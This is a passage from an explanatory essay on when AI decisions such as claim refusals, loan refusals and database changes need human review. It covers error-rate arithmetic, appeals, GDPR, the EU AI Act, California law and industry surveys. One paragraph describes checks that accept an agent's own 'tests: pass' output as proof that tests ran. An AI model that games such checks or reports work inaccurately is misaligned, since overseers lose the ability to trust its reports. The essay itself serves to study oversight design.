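The first four steps are hard to dispute. If the agent refuses a valid claim because it misread 8 June as 3 June, the customer gains nothing from the thousands of other claims it got right. The average may not describe that customer's risk either. In the earlier test, the agent was wrong on 6% of claims with handwritten receipts and 0.67% of those with printed ones, so customers of shops that write receipts by hand faced nine times the risk. The insurer can reduce this gap by setting an error limit for each group, but some customers in every group will still be wronged.

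The fifth step is weaker because it assumes that a reviewer would find the error. Handlers also make mistakes, and a customer wrongly refused by a tired handler has the same complaint as one wrongly refused by an AI system. Customers may be better protected by notice of the decision, an explanation, an appeal to someone who can change it, and repair of any harm.

Let d be the share of errors that reviewers catch, a the share of wronged customers who appeal successfully, and r the share of the harm that a successful appeal repairs. Review protects customers better than appeals when

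d > a × r

Suppose, as before, that the agent wrongly refuses 100 claims a day and a fifth of those customers appeal successfully. If the insurer then pays them in full, appeals correct 20 refusals. Reviewers who catch a third of the errors would prevent 33, while reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would prevent about 14. If clearer letters raised the share of customers who appeal successfully to half, appeals would correct 50, more than either group of reviewers would prevent.

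The wording of the letter matters because the customer knows things that neither the agent nor the handler does. A customer who reads "The damage happened on 3 June, before your policy began on 5 June" can see the mistake at once, which isn't possible if the letter only says "Your claim does not meet the policy terms". If a customer shows that the agent confused the day with the month, the insurer can also reopen every refusal that involved the same form, including those of people who never complained.

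Some people would object that a person deserves to have another person consider their case and give reasons, however accurate the decision is. Human error doesn't defeat that argument. But a handler who approves a refusal in 40 seconds has not considered the case either, and a proper hearing on appeal comes closer to what the customer wants.

### When an appeal is not enough

Appeals cannot help much when r is close to zero. Compensation does not undo a harmful prescription or restore a deleted file that had no backup. Delay can also make an error irreversible. If a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage and the seller finds another buyer, an apology six weeks later does not get the applicant the house. In such cases, a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors protects people better than a perfect appeals process.

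Appeals fail as a safeguard when almost nobody files them. People cannot contest a decision they don't know about, such as a fraud score that delays their claim without notice. Others lack the time, language skills or health to appeal. A patient refused urgent treatment, for example, may be too ill to appeal despite having the most to gain from it.

The insurer can use both review and appeals. If reviewers catch a third of 100 wrong refusals and a fifth of the remaining customers appeal successfully, about 53 errors go uncorrected, compared with 67 under review alone and 80 under appeals alone. This is still a poor result, so the insurer needs reviewers who catch more of the errors, as well as a review of every refusal.

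Reviewing every refusal is also much cheaper than reviewing every claim. If the agent proposes to refuse 13% of all claims, as it does on the luggage path, handlers would have about 1,300 to review each day. That would take 130 hours, or 19 people instead of 143, and cost $6,500. If handlers caught a third of the 100 errors, they would save slightly more than the review costs at $200 per error, and about $16,700 at $500 per error. Reviewing each refusal therefore makes sense, even though reviewing all 10,000 claims loses money.

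### Five tests

An organisation can decide which other decisions to keep under individual review by asking five questions:

- **Irreversibility:** Can anyone restore the earlier position, how quickly, and how often does the attempt work?
- **Severity:** How bad is a plausible error for the person who bears it? An average cost of $200 to the insurer says little about a customer who needed the money for rent.
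- **Legal effect:** Does the decision deny someone a right, or something of similar weight such as credit or a job?
- **Novelty:** Does the case differ from those that supplied the evidence for automation?
- **Difficulty of detection:** If the decision is wrong, who will notice, and when?

| Decision | Irreversibility | Severity | Legal effect | Novelty | Difficulty of detection | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
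| Pay a $20 refund | Low | Low | Slight | Usually low | Moderate | Coded limits and a sample |
| Refuse a $310 suitcase claim | Low if the customer appeals | Moderate | Yes | Usually low | High | A handler decides |
| Refuse a loan | High if the purchase falls through | High | Yes | Varies | Very high | A trained lender decides |
| Change a production database | Depends on the backup | Low to extreme | Usually indirect | Often high | Varies | An engineer approves what the team cannot undo |

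Workflows should require individual review when an error would be both severe and irreversible, or when it would affect someone's rights and probably stay hidden. This rule is better than adding up scores, because a familiar type of decision can still ruin someone. Novelty, by contrast, applies to single cases. A $20 refund normally needs no reviewer, but a refund request in a currency the shop has never handled should go to a person.

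The refund is the easiest of the four because checking it would cost $5, a quarter of the payment, and the shop can absorb the occasional mistake. Refusing the refund is a different decision, for the same reasons as refusing the suitcase claim.

Loan refusals are especially hard to check afterwards. A lender learns which approved borrowers failed to repay, but never learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Its records can therefore make an overcautious system look excellent. Having lenders decide a sample of refusals again helps, though they don't know whether those applicants would have repaid either.

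For the database, the type of change matters more than the label "production". A team can easily remove a new index (a structure that speeds up searches), but deleting customer records may be irreversible. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command when they saw one, so an approval prompt alone offers little protection. The engineer also needs to see which records will be deleted and evidence that the team has recently restored a backup. Better still, the company could keep deleted records for seven days before erasing them, so that deletions are reversible and the team might no longer need to approve each one.

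### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Such decisions are allowed only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented.

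A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In these situations, Article 22 therefore requires a human reviewer to be available afterwards, but not to review every decision. Outside the three exceptions, every significant decision needs real human involvement. An insurer would need to consider the stricter rules for health data before automating medical claims.

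A nominal approval may not count as human involvement. Guidelines adopted by the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and warn companies against fabricating a human role. The EU's Court of Justice also interpreted the rules broadly in its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, holding that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An insurer whose handlers approve nearly everything in seconds may still be subject to Article 22 of the GDPR.

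Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The article does not require them to review every decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

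Most of these duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance, but it does not mention luggage claims. Article 22 already applies to all of these decisions where its conditions are met.

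California goes further for health insurance. Under section 10123.135 of its Insurance Code, amended by Senate Bill 1120 and in effect since January 2025, an insurer may not let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that judgement, taking the patient's medical history into account. This requirement for individual review focuses on decisions that go against the patient, but it cannot guarantee that the professional will have enough time to make the judgement well.

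### Who answers for a nominal approval

Romanchuk and Bondar call the gap between signing and understanding a "responsibility vacuum". In their definition, someone has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises them as the one who makes it. Someone has capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what went into the decision, how it was reached and how it could be wrong. A vacuum exists for a decision D when:

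D took effect, and no person or body E had both authority over D and capacity for D

The definition covers decisions that are irreversible or where errors have serious consequences, including payments and software releases. Capacity depends on time and access to the evidence as well as skill, so an expert can lack it. If the insurer's 50 handlers have 2.1 minutes for a claim that takes 6 to review, the handler who approves the suitcase refusal has the authority to decide the claim but not the capacity to review it. An engineer who could trace the misread date has no authority to decide the claim.

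After a failure, the search for the responsible person can lead from one part of the system to another. In the software teams that Romanchuk and Bondar describe, each part did what its designers intended, but the reviewer points to the automated tests, and the tests turn out to rely on the agent's own report. In one example, a program looks for the text "tests: pass" in the agent's output and treats it as proof that the tests ran.

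The three remedies that Romanchuk and Bondar propose all have drawbacks. Limiting decisions to what people can verify preserves personal responsibility but gives up much of the speed of automation. Making someone responsible for a batch or a whole system requires new roles, and whoever fills them has to accept that some decisions will be wrong. Openly letting the system decide makes the organisation liable for the results, under legal rules that Romanchuk and Bondar consider largely undeveloped. They compare the present situation with high-frequency trading, where people remained nominally responsible for trades they could not follow, and regulators introduced circuit breakers only after failures.

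The argument is persuasive about the handler, but describing responsibility as "structurally undefined" goes too far. The contract still requires the insurer to pay the customer's valid claim, whoever approved the refusal. Companies also routinely answer for mistakes employees make when no manager is watching. A manager who chose the confidence threshold, saw the sample results and could have stopped the agent had both authority and capacity over the policy the agent followed, though not over the individual claim.

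Many large technology companies already assign responsibility to senior executives. For its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q2 2026* (2026), the accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveyed 100 senior leaders of US technology companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion. In 61% of cases, a named senior executive was accountable for decisions that AI informed or carried out, and in another 25%, the chief executive or executive committee was. These executives can't examine 10,000 claims a day, but they can fairly answer for the error rate they accepted, the evidence they asked for and how quickly they acted on it.

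Blame may still fall on the handler whose name is in the log. The insurer can prevent this by recording two kinds of release separately. "Individually reviewed" would mean that a handler opened the evidence and had time to judge it, and "released under policy" would name the manager who owns the policy. Handlers who run out of time should be able to leave a claim undecided without penalty.

### Where companies are drawing the line

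Recent surveys suggest companies have become more reluctant to remove human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on two surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said their organisations allowed some production changes on automated evaluation alone or were building towards it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Over the same period, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

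The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents. That leaves about 118, so the 56% is uncertain by about nine points either way, even if those people were a random sample. Only 32% already allowed such changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% only planned to, so the fall may partly reflect changes in companies' plans rather than in what their agents currently do.

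Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 19-point drop, which is larger than random variation would usually produce even if July's figure came from only 30 people. The change in the mix of respondents is also an unlikely explanation. Final purchasing decision-makers rose from 44% to 53% of respondents, but they were more permissive than average, so this should have raised the August figure. Within that group, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

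The more serious problem is that VentureBeat surveyed two separate groups of its readers and panel members, who chose to take part. The groups may have been very different, since use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and companies rarely adopt software that quickly. If much of that jump came from who answered, some of the fall in trust probably did too. The two surveys can't show that the same companies changed their minds or that a trend will continue.

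Respondents had reason for caution. Of those whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature in the past year pass internal tests and then cause a failure that affected customers. Plumb also found that about 30% named human review as the reliability investment that would grow most, almost the same share as in July.

In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology Q1 2026* (2026), 64% of technology leaders said they had identified high-risk uses where agents may not decide autonomously, compared with 43% across all industries in KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026). Neither publication gives its sample size or lists these uses. A larger share, 69% in technology and 57% overall, had a person validate agents' outputs without overseeing each action or decision. This is closer to Article 14's idea of oversight than to individual review.

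Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, reports a much more dramatic result from KPMG's October survey of technology leaders, in which the share with barred uses rose from 22% to 67% in a single quarter. Given KPMG's own first-quarter figure, the share would have fallen from 64% to 22% and then risen to 67%, all within 2026. With about 100 respondents, the sampling error for each figure would be only eight or nine points, too small to explain these swings. Companies are unlikely to have dropped their bans in spring and restored them by autumn, so a change in the question or the respondents is a better explanation. The 64% and 67% figures are consistent with a stable majority of large technology companies that keep some decisions away from agents.
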